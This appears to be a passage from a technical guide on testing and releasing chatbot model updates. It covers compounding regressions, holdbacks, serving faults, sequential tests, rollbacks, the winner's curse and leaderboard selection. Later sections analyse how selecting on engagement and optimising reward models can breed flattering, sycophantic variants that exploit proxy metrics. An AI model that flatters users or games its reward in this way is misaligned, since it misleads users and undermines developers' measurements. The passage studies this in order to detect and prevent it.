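After a full release, the new version becomes the control for the next test. If ten successive releases each raise a harm rate by 2%, the rate rises by 22% in total (1.02¹⁰ − 1), although no test compared versions more than 2% apart. A non-inferiority margin doesn't prevent this, because each test measures the margin from the previous release. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) describe the same concern at Netflix in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, where small slowdowns could add up to a much worse service.

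The individual steps are also much harder to detect than the total. If 5% of users click thumbs-down, a developer needs about 750,000 users per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a 2% relative rise. Detecting the full 22% rise takes about 6,900 per arm. So an occasional comparison with a much older version can reveal a decline that every release test was too small to find.

The easiest way to do this is to keep an old version of the model unchanged as a reference and include it in every offline evaluation. Each new variant has to do well against both the current control and the reference. Updating the grader can also change scores, even if the replies are equally good, so the developer should regrade the reference's replies with the new grader after each update.

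Offline comparisons can't show how people respond to a model over months, so some companies also keep a holdback, a random group of users who stay on an older version while everyone else gets the updates. Xu and colleagues advise against doing this by default, since many of LinkedIn's holdbacks ended without anyone learning anything. They recommend it for answering a definite question, such as whether an early effect will last. The question of whether a year of small updates has made a model less safe seems definite enough to justify a holdback.

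In the Copilot team's second phase, users kept slightly fewer characters of suggested code, though the fall wasn't statistically significant. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* doesn't compare the final model with the three-model system the team started from. A holdback could have provided that comparison and shown whether small losses had built up.

A holdback becomes less informative with age. After a year, the old model's training data is more out of date, the app may no longer suit the model, and its users may have started asking some questions elsewhere. If a later release fixes a dangerous fault, withholding the fix from people in the holdback is also an ethical problem, so the developer should end the holdback or apply the fix to both groups. Otherwise, the developer could start a new holdback every six months or so and let successive ones overlap, so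 that each lasts long enough to measure slow changes.

### Early users and novelty

The first people to get a new version are often employees, volunteers or customers in one country, and they may use the model differently from everyone else. Random selection helps, but heavy users are still overrepresented in the first day's data because they are the most likely to use the product that day.

Suppose 20% of users come every day and the other 80% come once a week. On any one day, daily users make up 64% of the visitors. If they all like a variant and everyone else dislikes it, 64% of the first day's users will like it, but only 20% of the full week's users will. This is one reason Xu and colleagues want at least a week at 50%.

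They also found that the effects of large changes to a page, good or bad, often fade as people get used to them. A chatbot's new tone may similarly attract a burst of thumbs-up clicks or complaints that has little to do with how good its answers are.

A staged rollout can make such a novelty effect appear to last, because each step adds users who are new to the variant. Suppose a variant raises satisfaction by 6 points in each user's first week and has no effect after that. In the first week, 10% of users get the variant, and the developer measures a gain of 6 points. In the second week, 50% get it, so four-fifths of the variant's users are new and the measured gain is still 4.8 points.

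To check whether a gain comes from novelty, the developer can group the results by how long each user has had the variant. If the gain shrinks between the first and second weeks for every group of users who started together, novelty is the likely explanation. If it shrinks for all groups on the same date, something else probably changed that day.

### Serving faults that look like model faults

The reply a user receives depends on the model's weights and also on the servers, the routing rules, and the code that turns the model's probabilities into words. A fault outside the weights can make a good model seem worse than it is.

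Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that engineers had set up for a coming version with a much longer context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.
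- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely words likely. A few people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer.
- In late August, new code for choosing the next word triggered a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The most probable word sometimes disappeared from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been masking this fault, and engineers removed it because they believed they had solved the underlying problem.

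The effect of the first fault was also diluted in the overall rate of bad replies. If misrouting made a bad reply ten times as likely (Anthropic gives no figure), that rate would have risen by about 7% at first and by 144% at the peak. The harm was uneven, because a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some users therefore had a much worse experience while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

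Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to small groups first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed across platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change. In the postmortem, it promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

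Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes to the product around the model.

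| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that repeated it at every later turn | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

None of these changed the model's weights. Because each affected different users on different dates, together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments made the second fault harder to find, and one of them suppressed it in most of the sessions that engineers used for testing. The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. It went out on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so anyone comparing that week with the one before could easily have blamed the new weights. When Anthropic later removed lines of the instructions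 one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both the new model and its predecessor.

OpenAI's investigation of its coding agent, Codex, was less conclusive. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that complaints were increasing although the main product metrics showed no problem. The team found no single large cause. It did find slightly worse results on some older hardware, which it removed, and a bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions and could make the model switch languages mid-sentence. To narrow the search, it also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a product on or off for chosen users.

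These faults can distort comparisons between variants because each variant usually runs on its own servers, and random assignment balances only the users across arms. A fault on the variant's servers can lead the developer to reject a good model, while a fault on the control's servers can hide a regression. For example, if a fault raises the control's harm rate from 10 to 12 per 100,000, a variant whose true rate is 12 will seem equally safe.

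To check for serving faults, the developer can start a fresh copy of the control on the same kind of servers, with the same software, as the variant, and compare it with the production model in an A/A test. The developer should also record the hardware, software version and route for every reply. Codex's improved feedback tool did this, so engineers could trace a complaint to the machine that had produced the reply.

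### Checking the results repeatedly

During a rollout, developers want to check the results every day and stop as soon as something is wrong. With an ordinary test, this produces far too many false alarms. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how often a test at the 5% level would give a false positive if it were repeated as the data came in. The probability is about 14% with five equally spaced looks and about 19% with ten. Five tests on separate data would give 23%. The error grows more slowly with repeated looks because they share most of their data, but it keeps growing. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, point out that a person who never stops looking will eventually find a significant difference between two identical versions.

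Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 experiments in which the two versions were identical, and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per arm. Two ordinary tests falsely detected a difference in 64 and 57 of the experiments. Their own method, which allows for repeated checks, did so in none. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated surveys. Checking after every ten respondents severely inflated the error rate of an ordinary test, while a test designed for continuous checking kept it below 5%.

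If the developer plans a few looks in advance, the simplest solution is a stricter threshold. With five equally spaced looks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each one keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

Johari and colleagues provide a method that allows any number of looks at the data. At each look, the developer calculates how well the data fit a range of possible differences between the versions, and divides that by how well they fit no difference. If the versions are identical, this ratio has an average of 1 at every look and at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. That limit is therefore also the highest possible chance of a false alarm for a developer who stops only when the ratio reaches 20. The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the highest ratio so far.

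Let d be the observed difference, V its squared standard error, and τ the typical size of difference the developer expects. In large samples, the ratio is approximately

Λ = √(V/(V + τ²)) × exp[d²τ² / (2V(V + τ²))].

In the first worked example, the difference for variant B was 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.30. With τ set at 0.5 points, the ratio is about 4 and the always-valid p-value is about 0.25, although the ordinary p-value was 0.019. If the difference stayed at 0.7 points, the ratio would reach 20 at around 17,000 users per arm. An ordinary test would need only about 7,000 users per arm to find the same difference significant, but it would be valid only if the results were checked once.

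The test needs this extra data because it can be stopped at any time. Using more than 40,000 past experiments on a commercial testing platform, Johari and colleagues compared their sequential test with an ordinary test whose sample size was ideal for the observed effect. The sequential test sometimes finished sooner, but it could also need two to three times as many users. In practice, nobody knows the effect beforehand. When the guess used to set the ordinary test's sample size was wrong by 30% or 50%, the sequential test was typically much shorter.

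The method's equivalent for confidence intervals is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid together however often someone checks the results. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes how Adobe built these into the testing service it offers to other companies.

Netflix uses sequential tests for canary releases, in which a small random group of users gets a new version of its app first. In one case, a bug stopped some devices from playing videos, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. In another, videos took slightly longer to start, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that Netflix's earlier approach would have taken 30 minutes or more.

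Their test compares the whole distribution of waiting times, because the average can stay the same while a few people wait much longer. Averages can also hide harmful behaviour in a chatbot. For example, a variant might be slightly less flattering in most conversations and extremely flattering in a few, leaving its average score unchanged. A second stopping rule ends the test once the data show that any difference is smaller than the developer's chosen tolerance. Without this rule, the test of a harmless version could run indefinitely.

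Rare harms will take far longer than 11 seconds to detect because they don't arrive in a constant stream, as events from Netflix's app do. To detect a doubling with an ordinary test, a developer needs about 24 harmful cases in the control arm. If that arm produces one case a day and the sequential test needs twice the data, the wait is about seven weeks. The developer can shorten the wait by adjusting for user differences measured before the test. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) finds that this kind of adjustment clearly shortened a streaming canary test. Adjustment will help less with harms that are hard to predict from a user's past behaviour.

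### Stopping sooner for harm than for benefit

The main argument for requiring less evidence to withdraw a variant early than to release it early is that a false alarm delays an improvement, while a missed regression exposes more people to harm every day. Early signs of benefit are also less trustworthy because they may come from heavy users or novelty, and waiting another week to confirm them usually does little harm.

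But Lindon and colleagues warn that false alarms erode trust in the tests and send developers looking for faults that don't exist. People who have investigated several false alarms may dismiss a real one. Stopping early also leaves little data for working out what went wrong. And if the variant is safer, delaying it keeps people on the more harmful version for longer.

Suppose 10 of every 100 variants are harmful. A strict rule stops 1% of the safe variants and catches 70% of the harmful ones, while a looser rule stops 10% of the safe ones and catches 90% of the harmful ones. The looser rule catches two more harmful variants but also stops about eight more safe ones. That is worthwhile if the harm is dangerous medical advice, but not if it is an occasional awkward phrase.

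The trade-off also gets worse with more metrics, since each one adds false alarms. The looser rule therefore makes sense only for a few severe harms that the developer chooses in advance.

LinkedIn made the opposite choice for its early steps. It accepted up to a 20% chance of expanding the rollout when a change was too risky, but only a 1% chance of holding it back when the change was tolerable. Xu and colleagues justify this by saying the company had other ways to identify bad experiments quickly. A developer can't assume the same for harms that users don't report or that take weeks to appear.

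On balance, the case for stopping sooner for harm is stronger, especially if stopping means a pause. The developer can stop adding users, have people read the flagged conversations, and resume if the replies are acceptable. A single confirmed reply that encourages suicide can justify a pause without a statistical test. The developer should wait until the planned end of the test before concluding that a variant is better. If the developer resumes the test after a pause, it should keep the earlier data in the analysis, since starting from zero would give a harmful variant a second chance to pass by luck.

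### Rolling back

A rollback moves users from the new version to an earlier one. To do it quickly, the developer needs the old weights, their system prompt and settings, and enough free servers to run the old version. The developer should also decide before the release which results will trigger a rollback and who can order one, because people who have worked on a variant for months may delay in the hope that its figures will improve.

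Even a well-prepared company may need time to move all its traffic. When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it first changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, then took about 24 hours to complete the rollback without disrupting the service. A quick prompt change like this is useful if the developer treats it as temporary. It creates a little-tested combination of model and prompt, and it can hide a fault without removing it.

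A developer can roll back a change before understanding the fault. Anthropic reversed its new word-selection code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September 2025, and for Opus 3 eight days later after noticing similar complaints. It couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as well. This precaution was reasonable because the change was optional and the possible damage was widespread. The decision is harder when a release combines several improvements, because a rollback removes all of them, including any safety fixes.

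Some of a variant's effects remain after the developer restores the old model. The old model will read any false or flattering statements the variant stored in the chatbot's memory, and will continue conversations the variant started. If the developer has recorded which version wrote each reply, it can find these memories, correct or delete them, and keep the variant's conversations out of later training data. The developer can't undo what people have already done on the variant's advice, so it may need to contact them after a serious fault.

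A rollback can also help identify the cause. If the old weights run on the variant's servers and the harm rate stays high, the fault is probably in the serving system. If the rate returns to its earlier level, the variant is the more likely cause, though the developer should check that nothing else changed on the same day.

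## False positives and inflated gains when the best of many variants is chosen

A developer who tests many variants and releases the best one tends to pick a variant that scored well partly by chance. Chance can make a variant that is no better than the control look significantly better, and it usually makes the winner's measured gain larger than the gain users will get. Both problems arise even if every test is well run and the metric measures what the developer cares about.

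### Many variants and many metrics

Comparing three variants with a control on 12 metrics takes 36 tests. If no variant differed from the control and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. Real tests are correlated, because the variants may share a control and many metrics move together, so the chance is usually lower. But the expected number of false positives is 1.8 whether or not the tests are correlated, and about half will look like improvements.

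The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 36 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, and the chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, however the tests are correlated. An outsider can check a published result by dividing 0.05 by its p-value, which gives the maximum number of tests for which the result remains significant. In the first worked example, variant B had a p-value of 0.019, which remains significant after correcting for two tests but not for three.

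Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never yields fewer significant results. The developer sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.001, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.30, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, because the threshold is 0.0125 for every test. The first three are significant under Holm, because the second and third thresholds rise to 0.0167 and 0.025. Holm is therefore the better default for a mixture of variants and metrics, although the matching confidence intervals are harder to calculate.

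Dunnett's test is for the narrower case where the developer compares several variants with one shared control on one metric. It accounts for the correlation that the shared control creates. With three variants and arms of equal size, its significance threshold is about 0.019, which is only slightly less strict than Bonferroni's 0.017.

All three methods reduce power. A Bonferroni correction for 36 tests needs roughly twice as many users as an uncorrected test to reach 80% power. If the developer names a single target metric in advance, the correction covers only three tests and needs about a third more users than an uncorrected test. Reducing the number of target metrics therefore helps much more than using a more sophisticated correction.

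### The winner's curse

Even without a significance test, the best of several estimates is usually too high. Let k equally good variants have a true effect μ, and let each estimate have an independent, normally distributed error with standard error s. The best estimate is μ + sM, where M is the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. If Φ(x) is the probability that one draw falls below x, all k fall below x with probability Φ(x)ᵏ. Differentiating this gives the density of M, so its average is

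E[M] = ∫ x · kφ(x)Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the normal density. For three variants this works out at 3/(2√π), or 0.85. The table below applies the formula to a chatbot on which 5% of users click thumbs-down whichever version they get, with 10,000 users in each arm.

| Equally good variants | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Apparent fall in complaints, separate tests (percentage points) | Apparent fall, one test with a shared control (percentage points) |
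|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 24 | 1.95 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

If the developer tests ten variants separately, the best will seem to cut complaints by about half a point on average, even though all ten are identical to the control. A shared control reduces this apparent gain because random error in the control's complaint rate shifts every comparison equally, so it doesn't affect which variant looks best. Quadrupling the number of users halves every figure in the last two columns.

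Variants usually do differ in their true effects, so picking the one with the best estimate does some good. Suppose the true effects on complaints average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the developer tests ten variants, each in a separate test, the one with the best estimate will on average appear 0.57 points better than the control but actually be 0.17 points better. The developer is right to prefer it to a variant picked at random, but about 70% of the reported gain is luck.

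The inflation can be smaller in offline tests because variants of one model tend to fail on the same prompts, so a lucky set of prompts raises all their scores together. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants can require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones.

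They also show how easily a developer could overestimate the correlation. In one family of five fine-tuned models, it was about 0.90 across all the questions of two benchmarks. But the overall score weighted the two benchmarks equally, and the smaller one, with under a tenth of the questions, supplied 91% of the score's sampling variance. The correlation for that score was only 0.46, which would make the winner's curse more than twice as large as it would be at 0.90. When the researchers resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92. Which correlation is right depends on what would change in a new version of the benchmark.

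In a live test, similarity between the variants does not provide this protection. Each arm contains different people, so chance affects each arm's results independently, even when two arms use copies of the same model.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that selection inflated the top scores on 14 public benchmarks by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two leading models had each scored 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

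### GitHub Copilot's reported gains

The Copilot team put 24 candidates into live tests and reported 12 metrics for each test. That makes 288 comparisons if every test finishes, with about 14 false positives expected if no candidate differs from its control. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* acknowledges that the team didn't adjust its p-values for the number of candidates or the number of metrics. It also acknowledges that the results for the released models come from the same tests the team used to select them, which can inflate the reported effects.

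Some of the gains easily survive a correction. For the final model and client, the reductions in delay have p-values below 0.00005, which is low enough even for 288 comparisons. The 10.06% fall in dismissed suggestions and the 2.93% rise in the share of users who accepted suggestions on at least two different days (p = 0.022) don't survive a correction for the 12 metrics in their own test. They also fail under Holm's method, where the four smallest p-values pass but the next one, 0.022, is above its threshold of 0.006.

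The standard error of the fall in dismissals is about 5 percentage points. If all ten candidates in the second phase had been equally good and the team had picked the one with the fewest dismissals, chance would have added 7.7 points to the apparent fall on average. The real inflation is probably much smaller, because the team judged each candidate on many metrics and on internal use, and later candidates built on lessons from earlier ones.

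Selection may have inflated the results more for another metric, the amount of suggested code that users still kept after five minutes. Five second-phase candidates had significant losses on this metric. The released model and client had a loss of 2.42%, which wasn't significant. When a team keeps rejecting candidates for a loss and releases one that passes, its true loss is likely to be somewhat larger than its measured loss.

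The separate test of a client setting that cut dismissals by 22.40% is only partly independent evidence, because its treatment group was the same group of users that produced the 10.06% figure. If those users happened to dismiss suggestions rarely, both results are too favourable.

Every experiment used a fresh sample of users, which gave some protection. If the team retested a candidate that had done well because its users were easy to please, the new test used different users.

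### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selection among variants also became an issue on Chatbot Arena, a public website that rates models by having visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many private variants there and could publish only the best. The researchers counted 27 variants from Meta in the period leading up to its Llama 4 release. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes with these companies on the ranking.

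Two identical copies of a Cohere model, submitted to measure the advantage, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper also simulates a company that tests many variants, but it reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

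LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with luck in the votes. LMArena believes a ranking should help companies find their best variant, and that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes arrive. Its own simulation put the gain from luck at about 11 points for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

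LMArena is right that a real improvement isn't a statistical error, and the 100-point figure shouldn't be read as inflation. But a company that publishes only its best result still exploits ordinary noise. The identical copies' scores had intervals of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of around 11 points if these are 95% intervals. At that precision, the best of 27 identical variants would on average score about 21 points too high. LMArena's lower figure implies much more precise scores, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on how many votes each variant gets.

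The rules have only partly changed since then. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes after release. This helps, but any earlier votes left in the score will still bias it somewhat. The April 2026 policy of Arena, as the site is now called, keeps this rule and still lets companies test several variants privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked for every result to be published permanently and for a strict limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records no move towards either between late April and October 2026.

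### Repeated attempts at a safety gate

A safety gate is a test that a variant must pass before release. If the gate passes a bad variant 20% of the time, and a team submits ten bad variants, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. To lower that chance to 20%, the gate must pass only 2.2% of bad variants, which takes about twice as many test cases for the same rate of false alarms.

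The 89% figure is based on the assumption that the gate's mistakes are independent. That assumption is reasonable if the mistakes come from a small test or from randomness in the model's replies. If they come from a fault that the gate doesn't cover well, similar variants will tend to pass or fail together, and the overall chance will be closer to 20%. For variants of one model, the chance is probably somewhere between the two.

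Non-inferiority tests have the same weakness. Extra variants, unlike extra guardrails, raise the chance of releasing a bad variant by mistake. If ten variants are exactly at the margin and each has an independent 2.5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one passes is 22%.

Previous failures should also make the developer more suspicious of a variant that passes. Suppose the gate passes 95% of good variants and 20% of bad ones. If a training recipe produces 10 bad variants in every 100, about 2% of those that pass will be bad, but if it produces 90, about 65% will be. A long run of failures suggests that the recipe mostly produces bad variants, so a team whose tenth variant is the first to pass has much weaker evidence of safety than a team whose first variant passed.

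Small tests make this worse. If ten checkpoints each have a 90% chance of passing any one case in Copilot's 19-case set, there is a 77% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The Copilot team says scores on this set aren't independent evidence of overall quality, because it uses them to choose checkpoints.

A developer can keep a second test in reserve and use it only on the chosen variant. If that test also misses 20% of bad variants, independently of the first, the chance of releasing one of the ten bad variants falls from 89% to 18%. If the developer can use the second test on every variant that passes the first, the chance is 34%. The second test therefore works best when the developer returns to training after a failure and reserves a new test for the next attempt.

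### Remedies and their costs

The most reliable way to correct an inflated gain is to test the winner against the control again, on new users, and report the result whatever it turns out to be. It is easy to underestimate the time and traffic this takes. In the earlier example, the winner seemed 0.57 points better but was really 0.17 points better. A developer who believed the first figure would plan a confirmatory test with about 22,000 users per arm, which would have only about a 13% chance of detecting the true gain. An 80% chance would require around 250,000 users per arm. A staged rollout can supply these users with little extra effort, as long as the developer analyses their data separately from the test that picked the winner.

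Shrinkage requires no extra traffic. It moves each estimate towards the average effect of similar past variants, and moves noisier estimates further. If true effects vary around zero with standard deviation τ, and the estimate has standard error σ, the developer multiplies the estimate by τ²/(τ² + σ²). With τ at 0.2 points and σ at 0.31, the factor is about 0.3, which reduces the winner's estimated gain from 0.57 points to 0.17. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a version of this approach.

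Shrinkage works only as well as the developer's guess about how much variants differ. It will make a rare variant that is far better than the rest look ordinary. The error is more dangerous when measuring harm, because shrinking a measured rise in harm towards zero makes a bad variant look safer. Developers should therefore apply their safety limits to the unshrunk estimates as well.

Other methods account for the selection in the analysis. *Inference on winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops estimates and confidence intervals for the option that came out best. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains a simple test for independent results, which accepts the winner only if its p-value is at most α times the runner-up's, where α is the significance level. A winner can therefore fail because another variant also did well. At the 5% level, for example,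 a winner with p = 0.001 passes if the runner-up has p = 0.30 but fails if the runner-up has p = 0.01. Intervals based on this approach can become extremely wide when the top variants have similar results, a problem that the hybrid method of Andrews and colleagues limits.

*SOTA or Luck?* uses resampling to correct the winner's inflated offline score. It repeatedly draws a smaller set of tasks, ranks the models on that set, and measures how far the winner's score exceeds its score on the full benchmark. It then scales the average excess to the full number of tasks and subtracts it from the winning score on the full benchmark. When the researchers picked winners on half of each benchmark and scored them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. The correction can't make up for tasks that don't resemble real use.

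A company may also want to know the combined effect of all its releases, which Lee and Shen (2018) of Airbnb estimate in *Winner's curse*. If a variant has true effect a and the company releases it only when its estimate exceeds a threshold c, the test adds an average false gain of σφ((c − a)/σ) to the company's total, where σ is the standard error and φ is the standard normal density. The true effect is unknown, so the method uses the estimate in its place. For 24 variants with no true effect, a standard error of 0.31 points and a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the false gain adds up to 0.43 points on average. The method suits a yearly total better than a decision about one variant, because substituting noisy estimates introduces further errors.

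These calculations are easier to trust if the team logs every attempt. Yang and Chen suggest that the people who run rankings ask companies for the number of candidates and a record of how they fixed the set before seeing any results. When the number is unknown, Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden attempts there could have been without invalidating a claim. The top claim on one ranking would hold for up to 11 attempts with a Bonferroni correction, and for up to 13 to 17 under their assumptions about how similar the variants were.

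Logging attempts takes little effort, but a team has to decide what counts as one. The correction for a live result shouldn't count all of Copilot's hundreds of training runs, because choosing a checkpoint by its offline score inflates that score but not the checkpoint's result with a new sample of users. It should count every variant that reached users, including those whose tests the team stopped early. For a safety gate, the team should count every variant submitted and every repeat test of the same variant.

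## How repeated selection puts pressure on the chosen metric

Retesting a winning variant on new users can confirm that its gain is real, but not that the gain is good for people. If a company releases its most engaging variant every few weeks, its model will gradually gain more of whatever makes variants engaging, which may include both better answers and flattery. This can produce a Goodhart effect, in which a metric becomes a worse guide to what it is meant to measure because people select or train on it.

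### Selection without training

Repeated selection can put pressure on the live metric even if the developer never trains a model on it. A farmer who breeds only from the cows that give the most milk changes the herd without editing any cow's genes. The herd also picks up other traits that tend to go with high yield, such as lower fertility.

Let E be a variant's engagement and H its harm rate, each measured in standard deviations from the average variant. If the two have a joint normal distribution with correlation r across variants, then

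H = rE + √(1 − r²)Z,

where Z is the part of harm that has nothing to do with engagement. Picking the most engaging of k variants raises E by the expected maximum of k normal draws, which is 1.54 for ten variants, and leaves Z at zero on average. Expected harm therefore rises by r times the expected maximum. With r = 0.3 and k = 10, it rises by 0.46 standard deviations per round.

Suppose 100 in every 100,000 users come to harm each week under the current model, and this rate varies between variants with a standard deviation of 5. One round of selection adds about 2.3 cases per 100,000 on average. An A/B test would need about 30 million users per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. A single release may not reveal the upward trend either, because harm falls in about 32% of rounds. After ten rounds, the expected rise is 23 cases per 100,000, and there is only about a 7% chance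 that the final model is safer than the first.

The ten-round figure depends on several assumptions:

- Each round's variants start from the last winner and inherit its traits. If the team goes back to the same base model and data each time, much of the drift disappears.
- The correlation and the spread between variants stay the same. In practice, the spread may shrink as the team runs out of ideas, or the correlation may grow once the harmless improvements are used up.
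- The test measures engagement perfectly. If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the test's errors one of 0.31, as in the earlier winner's curse example, the drift falls to 0.25 standard deviations a round. A larger test brings back more of the gain and more of the drift.
- Nobody rejects a variant for being harmful.

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. The correlation could be negative, since a variant that makes fewer mistakes may be both safer and more popular. Selection would then reduce harm.

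A single correlation can also mislead, because choosing the best of many variants depends mostly on what the top few are like. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result that needs no normal distribution. Let U be the share of candidates that score no higher than a given one. Picking the best of k changes the average of any behaviour h by

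k × Cov(h, Uᵏ⁻¹).

Their theorem is about choosing between replies from one model, but the same algebra applies to choosing between variants. Suppose 10% of variants flatter users and the developer picks the most engaging of ten. If the flattering variants are spread evenly over the top half for engagement, there is a 20% chance that the developer picks one. If they fill the top tenth, the chance is 65%. If they all fall between the 50th and 60th percentiles, it is only 0.5%. Flattering variants are more engaging than average in all three cases, but in the third, selection makes the developer much less likely to end up with one than picking at random would.

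The formula also shows why screening helps. If all the variants in a live test have the same low level of flattery, the covariance is zero, and choosing the most engaging one can't increase flattery.

### How selection compares with training on the metric

Researchers often measure optimisation by how far it moves a model from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new distributions. The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n replies and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This makes a reply at quantile U more likely by a factor of nUⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the chosen replies gives log n + (n − 1) × E[log U]. For the best of n, the average of log U is −1/n, so the divergence is

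log n − (n − 1)/n.

The unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses the natural logarithm instead of base 2. The formula is exact when no two replies tie. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats it as an upper bound in the general case.

Choosing one of ten variants amounts to 1.40 nats of selection, which measures how selective the developer has been, not how much the model's replies have changed. If each choice builds on the last, ten such rounds use 100 candidates and amount to 14 nats. A single choice would need about 3.4 million candidates to reach the same total.

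Training involves many more choices than selecting a variant does. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta for around 10,000 steps of 128 examples each, picking the best of four replies for each example. Each pick applies at most 0.64 nats of selection pressure, less than half as much as choosing one of ten variants, but a run included over a million picks. Training can therefore lead a model to start using a phrase because it earns a reward, while selection can only favour variants that already use it.

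Selection on a live metric uses what people actually did, which is an advantage over training against a reward model. A reward model only predicts what people would do, so training can exploit errors in the prediction as well as any gap between the metric and users' interests.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how optimising against a proxy metric affects the score it is meant to predict. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against the small ones, and scored the results with the large one. The large model's score rose and then fell, even as the small model's score continued to climb. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and initial language models,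 the large model's score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect, and warned against using KL to compare different methods. A developer therefore can't use the 14 nats above to judge whether ten rounds of selection are safer than one training run.

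Random error alone can't explain the fall. If a score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the measured gain, the same fraction as in shrinkage for the winner's curse, so the expected true value rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

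Training directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve fits this method. Correcting for reply length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

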